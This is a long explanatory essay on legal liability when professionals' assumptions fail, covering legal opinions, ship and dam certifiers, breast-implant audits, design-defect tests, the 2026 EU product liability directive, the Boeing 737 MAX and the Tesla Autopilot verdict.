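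The two dissenting judges thought that Laster had replaced Baker Botts's reading of the agreement with his own. They conceded that the record was "far from perfect" for Loews's side, but didn't think it showed bad faith. They are right that a lawyer can honestly adopt an aggressive reading of a contract. The stronger evidence of bad faith is that the firm considered practical effects only when they helped its client.

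No award for the breach has stood so far, because the general partner is still protected from damages. The Delaware Supreme Court sent back a claim that Loews wrongfully caused the breach, and in January 2026 it also sent back a claim that Loews and its affiliates were unjustly enriched by the buyout (*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026)). Loews Corporation listed both claims as outstanding when it reported its 2025 results.

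Boardwalk's public investors couldn't reject Baker Botts's assumptions the way Fortress could have rejected Dechert's, by refusing to lend. Baker Botts's opinion was addressed to the other side, and it took away the investors' right to keep their investment. Traynor cited their lack of choice as a reason to hold the lawyer to the same standard as one who writes for an outsider. The Florida Bar Business Law Section advises lawyers to consider whether they will be able to give an opinion honestly before a contract makes it a condition of a deal, because the client may pressure them when the time comes.

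### When stating an assumption protects the person who made it

These disputes suggest that stating an assumption tends to protect a professional if the people relying on the opinion can see and understand the assumption, if checking it wasn't part of the job, and if the professional had no good reason to think it false. This rule is only approximate because the courts were applying different laws. *Boardwalk*, for example, decided whether a client had met a condition in a contract, not whether its law firm had to pay anyone.

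Suppose the warehouse company asks an engineering consultant whether a new fleet of forklifts can safely move 400 pallets an hour. The consultant relies on the vendor's braking records and says yes. The records are false, the forklifts have to run at half speed, and the company loses £500,000 in business. (If a forklift injured someone, the consultant might owe wider duties, as inspectors of physical safety sometimes do.)

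If the consultant wrote "I have assumed that the vendor's braking records are accurate and have not tested them" and had no reason to doubt the records, the company probably has no claim. This situation is similar to *Fortress*. The company knew which check was missing and could have paid for it or asked the vendor to guarantee the records.

Suppose the consultant wrote the same sentence after seeing an email in which the vendor's engineers admitted that the records came from a lighter forklift. The sentence would still be true, but the company would naturally take it to mean that the consultant knew of no problem. The consultant would probably be liable. *Boardwalk* and *Omnicare* suggest this, although neither case decided such a claim. The right outcome is less clear if the consultant had only a vague suspicion, because careful professionals have vague suspicions about most of what they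 rely on. A court would probably ask whether a competent consultant would have looked further or warned the client.

If the consultant didn't mention the records, the company could reasonably think the consultant had tested the brakes. But silence alone doesn't make the consultant negligent. Højgaard's designer wasn't negligent in relying on the faulty value in J101, because competent engineers trusted it. The consultant would lose if a competent consultant would have tested the brakes or checked the records, just as S&P lost over a number it could easily have calculated.

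The terms of the job can change the first of these answers. If the company had hired the consultant specifically to find out how well the forklifts brake, assuming the vendor's records are right would replace the work the company was paying for. The consultant could still offer a cheaper review of the paperwork, but would have to make clear that it covered only the paperwork.

Professionals have a reason to list as many assumptions as they can, since each one may move some of the risk to the client. But a long list can make it hard to notice the one assumption that matters. The client would learn more if the professional also said which assumptions were most doubtful and what it would cost to check them.

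With that information, the company can decide whether a check is worth buying. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that the braking records are false, the expected loss is £10,000. A £3,000 brake test is then worth buying if it would catch more than 30% of false records in time to avoid the loss. If the consultant never mentions the records, the company doesn't know to test them.

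## The liability of firms that certify ships, dams and medical devices

Certifiers are firms paid to inspect or analyse something and state that it meets a standard. A shipowner, mine operator or implant maker usually chooses the certifier, pays it, and can choose another one next time. If the certificate is wrong, most of the harm falls on strangers such as passengers, patients and people who live below a dam. The engineering consultant, by contrast, wrote for the warehouse company, which paid the fee and could read the assumptions. S&P was in a position similar to a certifier's when it rated the Rembrandt notes for ABN Amro. Experiments on auditors suggest that who pays them affects what they report.

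People who suffer a loss but have no contract with the certifier usually have to show that it owed them a duty of care. English courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough (proximity), and whether imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. A claimant can satisfy the first two tests and still lose on the third.

### Three ships

Classification societies write rules for building and maintaining ships, and survey ships to see whether they comply. A ship that complies is "in class". An owner can't realistically trade without class, because insurers would charge far too much and no sensible customer would hire the ship.

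In February 1986 the *Nicholas H* was carrying lead and zinc from South America when her hull cracked. She anchored off Puerto Rico, where a surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. That would have meant unloading the cargo, and the owners objected. The surveyor changed his mind after some temporary welding, and the ship sailed on 2 March. The welds cracked the next day, and she sank a week after sailing.

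The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but a legal limit based on the ship's tonnage allowed the cargo owners to recover only about $500,000 from the shipowner. They sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the claim by four votes to one. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that NKK's surveyor had been careless and that his carelessness had sunk the ship, but the majority held that NKK still owed the cargo owners nothing.

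Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, based much of his reasoning on insurance. Cargo owners insure their cargo, shipowners insure their liability for it, and both sets of premiums reflect the limits on what a shipowner has to pay. If cargo owners could also sue the society, it would need more insurance and would pass the cost to shipowners, who would lose part of the protection the limits gave them. Steyn also stressed that NKK was a non-profit body working for safety at sea, that it carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and that it had no limit on its liability comparable to the shipowner's.

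Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought the relationship could hardly have been closer, because the surveyor knew that the ship was fully loaded and that the cargo would be lost if she sank. He called the argument about extra insurance "mere guess work", correctly pointing out that nobody had produced evidence of what it would cost or who would pay for it. But Lord Steyn had noted that the real claimants in such cases are often the cargo owners' insurers. A duty of care would then mostly move the loss from one insurer to another, with legal costs for both. This reasoning is much weaker when the claimant is an injured person.

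In the Second Circuit's *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the shipowner itself sued. The cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia in June 1984, about two weeks after the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) issued the ship's certificates. The ship could stay afloat with any two of its thirteen watertight compartments flooded, and the rock flooded only two at first. Water then spread through two holes in an internal wall and through waste pipes without valves, defects that ABS had not reported.

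The owner claimed $264 million. Bahamian law gave ABS immunity for the certificates it had issued on behalf of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered, so the federal appeals court had to decide only whether ABS was liable for its private classification certificate. The court held that a shipowner can't treat such a certificate as a guarantee that its own ship is sound, because the owner controlled the ship and couldn't delegate its duty to make the ship seaworthy. It compared the owner to a truck owner who neglects the brakes and then sues the inspection service.

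The court also thought that ABS's fee of $85,000 was too small to have been meant to cover a loss of this size. It put the claim at 700 times the fee, though its own figures give about 3,100 times. At that ratio, even a 1 in 3,100 chance of having to pay such a claim would have made ABS's expected loss equal to the whole fee, leaving nothing to pay surveyors. Insurers routinely accept small payments to cover large losses, but they do so deliberately and with a limit. The argument is also partly circular, since the fee was low because nobody expected ABS to pay. It is stronger against a client, who agreed to the fee, than against a drowned passenger's family, who did not. The court said that a third party who had relied on the certificate would be in a different position.

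Otto Candies, an American company, was such a third party. In December 1999 it agreed to buy a Japanese ferry, the *Speeder*, on condition that NKK restored the ship's class with no outstanding defects. NKK issued a clean certificate, and Otto Candies paid. When the ship reached Alabama, a surveyor from ABS found leaking fins, missing pumps, a damaged engine and corroded fuel connections that were a severe fire hazard. An expert witness described many of the defects as open and obvious. NKK had to pay the $328,096 repair bill.

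In *Otto Candies, L.L.C. v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai Corporation* (2003), the Fifth Circuit held the classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) liable mainly because it knew about the sale and knew that its certificate would guide this buyer, even though the two had never communicated directly. It would not have been enough for NKK to foresee that somebody might rely on the certificate. The court ruled out similar claims for negligent misrepresentation by sailors, passengers, cargo owners and others unless the society knew that it was providing the certificate for their benefit.

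Requiring actual knowledge lets a certifier see how much liability it is taking on before it sets a fee. NKK could have charged more for a survey tied to a sale, or refused the job. Awkwardly, though, the rule lets a company that overpaid for a ferry recover its repair bill, while passengers who never saw the certificate would need another legal basis for a claim if the same ferry caught fire.

Even a buyer who fits the rule may not be able to sue in the court of its choice. Another buyer later relied on *Otto Candies* to sue the classification society DNV, but the Fifth Circuit held in 2006 that a clause in DNV's own rules required the buyer to bring the claim in Norway.

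### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that it had filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. PIP collapsed, and a French court convicted its founder of fraud. PIP's liability insurance with Allianz covered only harm in France, and the EU Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU rules against discrimination by nationality didn't invalidate that limit. This left many women with only one solvent company to sue, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

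Under the EU law of the time, an implant manufacturer hired a private certifier, called a notified body, to examine the design and audit the system meant to keep production in line with it. TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's implants was a conditional guarantee that they would be acceptable if PIP made them as its paperwork described. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, so PIP could hide its industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors never examined PIP's business records or had the implants themselves inspected.

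Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient whose implants had been removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

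The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because there had been no warning signs to alert TÜV Rheinland. In 2020 the same court accepted, in a claim by a health insurer, that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

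French courts reached a different conclusion about the same audits. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the reversal in October 2018. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix and Paris both found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The Paris case alone involved about 2,700 women.

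The disagreement was largely about what counts as a warning. Anyone who compared PIP's purchases of medical gel with its implant sales would have noticed that it bought far too little gel. On the German view, TÜV Rheinland had no reason to open the purchasing records, and because it didn't open them, it never saw the evidence that would have given it a reason. The French courts in effect treated control of raw materials as part of the production system that TÜV Rheinland had agreed to audit. The French view seems better to me, because the German rule gives a certifier the most protection from liability when it checks the least.

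The EU regulation that replaced the old rules in 2021 removed some of the difficulty by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years.

### The Brumadinho dam

PIP hid the false assumption from its certifier. At the Brumadinho dam in Brazil, the certifier knew its calculation depended on doubtful assumptions and listed several of them.

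The mining company Vale used the dam to hold back tailings, the wet, sandy waste left after processing iron ore. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German company TÜV SÜD (which is separate from TÜV Rheinland) certified the dam as stable a few months before it collapsed on 25 January 2019. The collapse killed 272 people, according to *Schadensersatzprozess gegen TÜV Süd geht weiter* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports a criminal complaint over the disaster.

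Engineers describe a dam's stability with a factor of safety, which is the strength available to resist sliding divided by the force that causes it. At 1, the dam is on the point of failing. The calculated factor depends on how the engineer assumes the tailings will behave. A *drained* analysis assumes that water has time to seep out as the load changes, and that friction between the grains holds the material together. An *undrained* analysis assumes that the water stays trapped. Loose, wet tailings tend to contract, and when the water can't escape, it takes the weight and friction between the grains falls. In the worst case the material liquefies and flows.

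*Application of bursting pressure and conventional drained behavioural theory* (Wates, 2024) reports that an expert panel found the dam's factor of safety had been adequate assuming drained conditions, but concluded that the dam failed in an undrained manner.

For the undrained case, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 and accepted the dam against a minimum of 1.05. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) adds that the most dangerous failure surface ran from the top of the dam to just above its foundation, so the whole dam would fail at once. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which sued Vale in 2022 over its statements to investors about its dams, treated 1.3 as the proper minimum.

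A dam with a calculated safety factor of 1.3 stays up unless the engineers have overestimated its strength by about 30%, but at 1.09 an overestimate of 9% is enough for it to fail. If the true strength is normally distributed around the engineers' estimate, with a standard deviation of 10% of that estimate, the chance that the dam can't carry its load in undrained conditions is about 1% with a factor of 1.3 and about 20% with a factor of 1.09.

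TÜV SÜD had little reason to think its estimate was that good. World Mine Tailings Failures notes that the calculation depended on unreliable measurements of water pressure, that none of the instruments for detecting movement had been installed correctly, and that there was no information about what might trigger liquefaction.

Some of the certifier's staff had doubts. Fox News (2019) quoted an internal email from May 2018 about the liquefaction study, "everything points that it won't pass", and another from November saying the dam had "a liquefaction problem". Investigators concluded that the company certified the dam despite the low result by attaching conditions, such as that there be no explosions nearby, even though the dam was at an iron ore mine, where people use explosives, according to a BBC report summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

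An assumption like that might have protected TÜV SÜD against Vale, which received the report and knew what happened at its own mine. It didn't help the people downstream, who couldn't read the condition or enforce it. The condition may also have been the wrong one, since *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) attributes the collapse to slow deformation inside the dam combined with heavy rain, which weakened material that had been only partly wet.

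Brazilian authorities found that Vale hired another firm, Tractebel, for the September 2018 certificate, and went back to TÜV SÜD when Tractebel's inspectors refused to approve the dam, according to Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*. The BBC's *How German firm approved Brazil dam before it burst* reported that two firms had refused and lost the work, and that there was some evidence that people within TÜV SÜD worried about its own contracts. In March 2019, after the collapse, TÜV SÜD told Vale that it couldn't confirm the stability of nine dams because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

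TÜV SÜD has always denied liability and maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. It has also said that the declaration described the dam's condition when TÜV SÜD sent it to Vale. The same is true of most certificates, but a dam has to remain stable after it is certified.

Nearly eight years after the dam collapsed, no court has decided whether TÜV SÜD must pay the victims who sued it in Germany. About 1,500 relatives, survivors and others, including two municipalities, are claiming more than €600 million in Munich. The court began hearing engineers as witnesses on 2 December 2026, and the last of three hearings is due on 10 December. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff met a German engineer to raise their concerns, and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards (Knauth, 2026, *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*). This matters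 because the court is considering whether the defendant, the German parent company, bears any responsibility for what happened in Brazil. The technical reports the court commissioned still hadn't arrived in late November, according to the news agency KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026).

Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but haven't charged anyone. They expect to finish by early 2027, and the deadline for prosecution is January 2029. In Brazil, prosecutors charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and sixteen individuals in early 2020. Both companies dispute the claim that senior officials knew the dam was unsafe (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit*). The criminal trial started in February 2026.

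### When a certifier owes strangers a duty

Courts are most willing to impose a duty when the certifier knew who would rely on the certificate and why, as NKK did with the buyer of the *Speeder*. They are least willing when the claimant was responsible for the defect, like the owner of the *Sundancer*, or was a business insured against the loss.

Courts are much more willing to hold certifiers liable for physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a home-built light aircraft crashed. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had certified it as airworthy and the association he worked for both owed the passenger a duty of care. *Marc Rich* didn't prevent this, although the passenger had no more contact with the inspector than the cargo owners had with NKK's surveyor. People in aircraft don't usually insure themselves against a bad inspection, and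 the purpose of the inspection was to keep them alive. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly about purpose in *Schmitt*.

Even when a certifier owes a duty of care, the victim must still prove carelessness, which usually depends on whether the certifier ignored a warning. The emails are therefore very important at Brumadinho. If TÜV SÜD's engineers had honestly believed in the calculation, and other competent engineers would have accepted a safety factor of 1.09, the company would have a defence much like that of Højgaard's designer, who trusted the wrong value in the J101 standard.

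The standard argument against wide liability is that certifiers would avoid the work where they are most needed. Steyn feared that classification societies would become defensive and might refuse to survey the ships that most urgently needed surveying. The Fifth Circuit had the same worry about old and damaged vessels, and added that owners might take less responsibility for safety if they could blame someone else.

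If NKK had lost one case the size of *Marc Rich* every year and spread the $5.7 million over its 14,500 surveys, each survey would have cost about $390 more, which would hardly have ended the business of classifying ships. One judgment a year for the amount claimed over the *Sundancer* would have added about $18,000 to each survey, and that might have ended it. The argument for restricting liability is therefore much stronger for rare, enormous losses than for ordinary ones.

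Certifiers have survived some large judgments. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the Italian classification society RINA liable for the pollution, along with the oil company Total and others, but RINA still classifies ships.

A certifier's refusal may be a good result. Tractebel did its job when it declined to approve the dam at Brumadinho, but Vale could hire another firm. Liability would have given the next firm a reason to refuse as well. Refusals do harm if the ship or dam stays in use without inspection, but an owner who needs a certificate to get insurance or permission to operate has to make repairs or stop operating.

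The reply doesn't resolve accumulation risk. A society that writes its own rules can repeat one mistake across hundreds of ships, as DNV did across several wind farms, and no insurer will sell it unlimited cover for that. A cap on liability, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would deal with much of this. EU law already allows something similar when classification societies inspect ships on behalf of governments. If a government has to compensate the victims of a society's negligence, it can recover the money from the society. It may agree to limit that amount, but the limit must be at least €4 million for death or injury and €2 million for damage to property. For a disaster like Brumadinho, €4 million would be far too low to compensate the victims, but it might still be enough to make the certifier's insurer ask why a safety factor of 1.09 was acceptable.

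## Product liability when users or surroundings differ from what the designer assumed

Unlike a passenger who sues the certifier of a ferry, a person who sues the manufacturer of a defective product usually doesn't have to prove that somebody was careless, because product liability is strict. The manufacturer's assumptions still matter because they affect whether the product counts as defective. No design is safe in all conditions. A ladder needs firm ground, and a tyre is safe only up to a certain speed. When somebody gets hurt outside the conditions the manufacturer assumed, the manufacturer can argue that the product wasn't defective.

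### Two tests for a defective design

A ladder that leaves the factory with a cracked rung is defective because it differs from the manufacturer's design. Judging whether the design itself is defective is harder, since every ladder made to it is exactly as the designer intended.

American courts mainly use two tests for design defects. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. European law has a similar test based on the safety people are entitled to expect. The *risk-utility test* compares the design with a safer one. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law many courts follow, adopted this test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it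 out made the product not reasonably safe.

The safety case for the warehouse company's forklifts relied on the floors being dry. Suppose the vendor could have added a sensor that slows a forklift on wet floors, at a cost of £250 per vehicle. Over its life, each forklift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of skidding on a wet patch and hitting someone, and the average harm is £800,000, so the expected harm is £800 per forklift. If the sensor would prevent three-quarters of these accidents, it would prevent £600 of expected harm for £250, and the vendor will struggle to defend leaving it out. But the sensor would have had no benefit in the vendor's analysis, because the vendor assumed the floors were dry. A jury applying the risk-utility test has to estimate how likely they are to be wet.

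The vendor might have printed "dry floors only" in the manual. If this halved the skids, the sensor would still save £300, which is more than it costs. Similarly, under the *Restatement*'s commentary, a warning that leaves much of a risk in place isn't enough when the manufacturer can reasonably design out that risk.

The consumer-expectations test can give a different answer, or none. Few warehouse workers know whether a forklift can detect water. For a new technology, people's expectations may come mostly from advertising, so manufacturers have reason to be careful about what they promise.

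### When "outside the intended conditions" works as a defence

In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 mph. The tread came off a rear tyre, and the crash killed him and injured his passenger. The tyres weren't designed for speeds above 85 mph. The Fifth Circuit accepted that driving so fast wasn't normal use, but held Ford and Goodyear liable because it was foreseeable, especially since Ford had marketed the Cougar for its performance. Ford mentioned in the owner's manual that sustained high speeds required special tyres, but didn't tell owners whether their cars had them.

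A manufacturer therefore has to plan for how people are likely to behave, including people who ignore instructions. It has a better defence if it built in a protection and somebody else removed it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production process, and the machine injured a 17-year-old worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design because the machine had been safe when it was sold, even though there was evidence that the manufacturer knew what its customer was doing to such machines.

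The same court limited this defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A supermarket had taken the guard off a meat grinder, which then injured another 17-year-old. The court held that a manufacturer might still be liable in such a case for failing to warn people about using the grinder without its guard. The two decisions are more consistent than they may seem, because printing a warning costs far less than designing a guard that nobody can remove.

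Changes to a product don't always protect its manufacturer. Rabb (2026) reported in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

The defence can also succeed on causation. If the worker deliberately drove the forklift off a loading dock, a wet-floor sensor would not have helped, so a claim about the missing sensor should fail. But if the steering failed on a wet floor and would also have failed on a dry one, the water is irrelevant.

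A condition stated in the manual protects the designer much less than one the product enforces. If a forklift is built not to move on a wet floor and the warehouse disconnects the sensor, the vendor is in a position like Reed-Prentice's. But such a forklift will annoy customers, so vendors often leave the condition in the manual.

### Why following a standard usually isn't a full defence

The classic case on industry custom began in March 1928, when a gale sank two of the coal barges that the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing up the US east coast. Other tugs had sheltered after hearing the weather forecast by radio, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner argued that most tug companies didn't supply radios, and only one line did so routinely.

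In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument that following common practice is enough to show reasonable care. He wrote that common practice is often a good guide to what is reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio receiver was cheap and would have saved the barges, which were lost in a storm. This was not a product liability case, but courts treat custom similarly when they judge a design. Under the *Restatement*, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addresses. Compliance counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not settle whether the product is defective.

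There are exceptions. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims over medical devices approved through the strictest federal process. European manufacturers have a defence if a mandatory legal requirement caused the defect, although a voluntary industry standard doesn't count.

If following industry practice were a full defence, insurers could predict claims more easily. But an industry could then decide how much safety it owes to strangers, and a wrong value in a standard would leave all of the victims uncompensated. The current rule also creates a problem for insurers, because if a jury condemns a design that every manufacturer uses, claims may follow against all of them (accumulation risk). Højgaard's designer avoided a finding of negligence by using the same equation as its competitors, but in a product liability case that fact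 would have been only part of the evidence.

### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Since 1985, European law has let a manufacturer escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. Lawyers call this the *development risks defence*. The EU Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what its industry normally did. The court's adviser had suggested that research published only in Chinese by an academic in Manchuria might not count as accessible.

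An English judge narrowed the development risks defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a claim by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For some of the period, no test could identify the infected blood. The judge held that the defence was still unavailable, because doctors knew that some blood carried the virus. Under this ruling, once people know about a risk, a supplier can't escape liability by showing that it couldn't tell which units were dangerous.

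For a conditional guarantee, the defence might cover an assumption that all available science supported. It is unlikely to cover one that the designer listed as uncertain, since writing "we assume that X" is some evidence that the designer could imagine X being false. This creates an unfortunate incentive to leave assumptions out of the file, but the incentive is weakened because the test is what anybody could have discovered, whether or not the designer recorded it.

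In Florida, by contrast, a jury must consider the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product, not when the injury happened. This protects the manufacturer from being judged in hindsight, but the state of the art is for the jury to weigh and isn't an automatic defense.

### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products marketed from 9 December 2026. It is already law, unlike proposals for liability rules specific to AI. It covers software, including AI, whether the software runs inside a machine or on a remote server, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

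The directive still tests a product against the safety people are entitled to expect, but adds to the list of things a court must consider. The list includes the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale, and the other products people can be expected to connect it to. An AI vendor that assumes its system will work alone, or behave next year as it did in testing, therefore has to consider whether those assumptions are realistic.

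For cases where a designer's assumptions fail, the new directive's largest change is to extend liability to some defects that arise after a product is put into circulation. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at that point. The directive removes this defence if the defect results from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as that was within the manufacturer's control. To use the development risks defence, a manufacturer that still controls the product after putting it into circulation must also show that nobody could have discovered the defect during that period of control.

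Suppose the Java search bug had been in a hospital device that its manufacturer could update remotely, and the device crashed and injured a patient when its list passed a billion entries. Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could at least have argued that the device was safe when sold, but under the new directive it would have to explain why it didn't send out the fix. The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, and a manufacturer generally isn't responsible if the owner failed to install one.

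Claimants will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

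Contract terms can't exclude this liability, so a manufacturer can't use its terms of use to shift the risk of a false assumption to an injured person. Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of non-professional data. A company that loses business because its software failed must still rely mainly on its contract.

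### The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot who responds at once

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed off Indonesia. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

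The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would notice at once, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for cutting off the trim motors. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft put the assumed response time at four seconds.

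Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with an MCAS malfunction, so it classified the malfunction as "major" in normal flight. Under the usual guidelines for airliners, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. The assumption about pilots therefore made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times higher than it would have been for a catastrophic failure. It also helped to justify a design in which MCAS relied on one sensor at a time.

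Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but it didn't reproduce the sensor failure. In the accidents, that failure also set off a violent shaking of the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that the accident crews, and the crew that flew the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, hadn't responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers study how pilots react to all the alerts that a failure would produce.

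Pilots also had little chance to prepare because the manuals didn't mention MCAS. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how widely MCAS operated, so the FAA left MCAS out of its training requirements. Boeing also had some contrary evidence. According to the House committee, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. One test of one pilot doesn't establish how pilots generally behave, but it would have made it very hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

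Boeing could argue that it had followed FAA guidance. The NTSB noted that this guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions about pilots and didn't clearly tell them to consider multiple alerts. No jury had to weigh that argument, because in November 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. Most of the claims settled. In the first to reach a verdict, in November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded about $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

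The criminal case was about deceiving the regulator and didn't depend on whether the design was defective. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States. About $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families, while the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a guilty plea that December, and in 2025 the government made a new deal in which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

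Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' liability insurers funded a $237.5 million settlement.

### *Benavides v. Tesla* and the attentive driver

Airline pilots train for years to respond to failures. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, relied on ordinary car owners to do something similar.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car was doing 62 mph when it passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

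The owner's manual stated the assumed conditions for using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane: only on highways and limited-access roads, and "with a fully attentive driver". Neither condition was met when McGee crashed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes how little the car did to enforce them. Drivers could turn on Autopilot anywhere from a motorway to a two-lane county road like the one McGee was on. The car evidently distinguished between types of road, because it limited Autopilot's cruise control to 45 mph off the highway, but a driver could override the limit by pressing the accelerator.

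The car also monitored the driver's attention, mainly by checking for hands on the wheel. In the three months that McGee owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and carried on. He had already been locked out once on the day of the crash. Seshia and colleagues recommend monitoring assumptions in this way, but monitoring produces evidence of how often the assumptions fail, which makes the failures foreseeable. A manufacturer that collects this evidence and does little with it may be worse off in court than one that never collected it.

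Judge Beth Bloom allowed the main design claims to go to trial. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed to handle.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and assessed compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla owed its share of that, more than $42 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. Legal costs and the value of avoiding a precedent aside, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla put its chance of losing such a sum below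 about one in four.

The bystanders would have been better off in the EU, where a third party's contribution to an accident doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. Tesla would have owed them the full compensatory damages and would have had to recover McGee's share from him.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Its motion is a good catalogue of the defences that a manufacturer can use when an assumption fails:

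- **Custom.** More than 70 car models offered driver assistance in 2019, and only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to mapped roads. Only four used a camera to watch the driver.
- **State of the art.** No car on sale could have stopped by itself in those conditions.
- **Trade-offs.** Automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps other crashes.
- **Causation.** McGee had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he would have avoided the crash had he watched the road.

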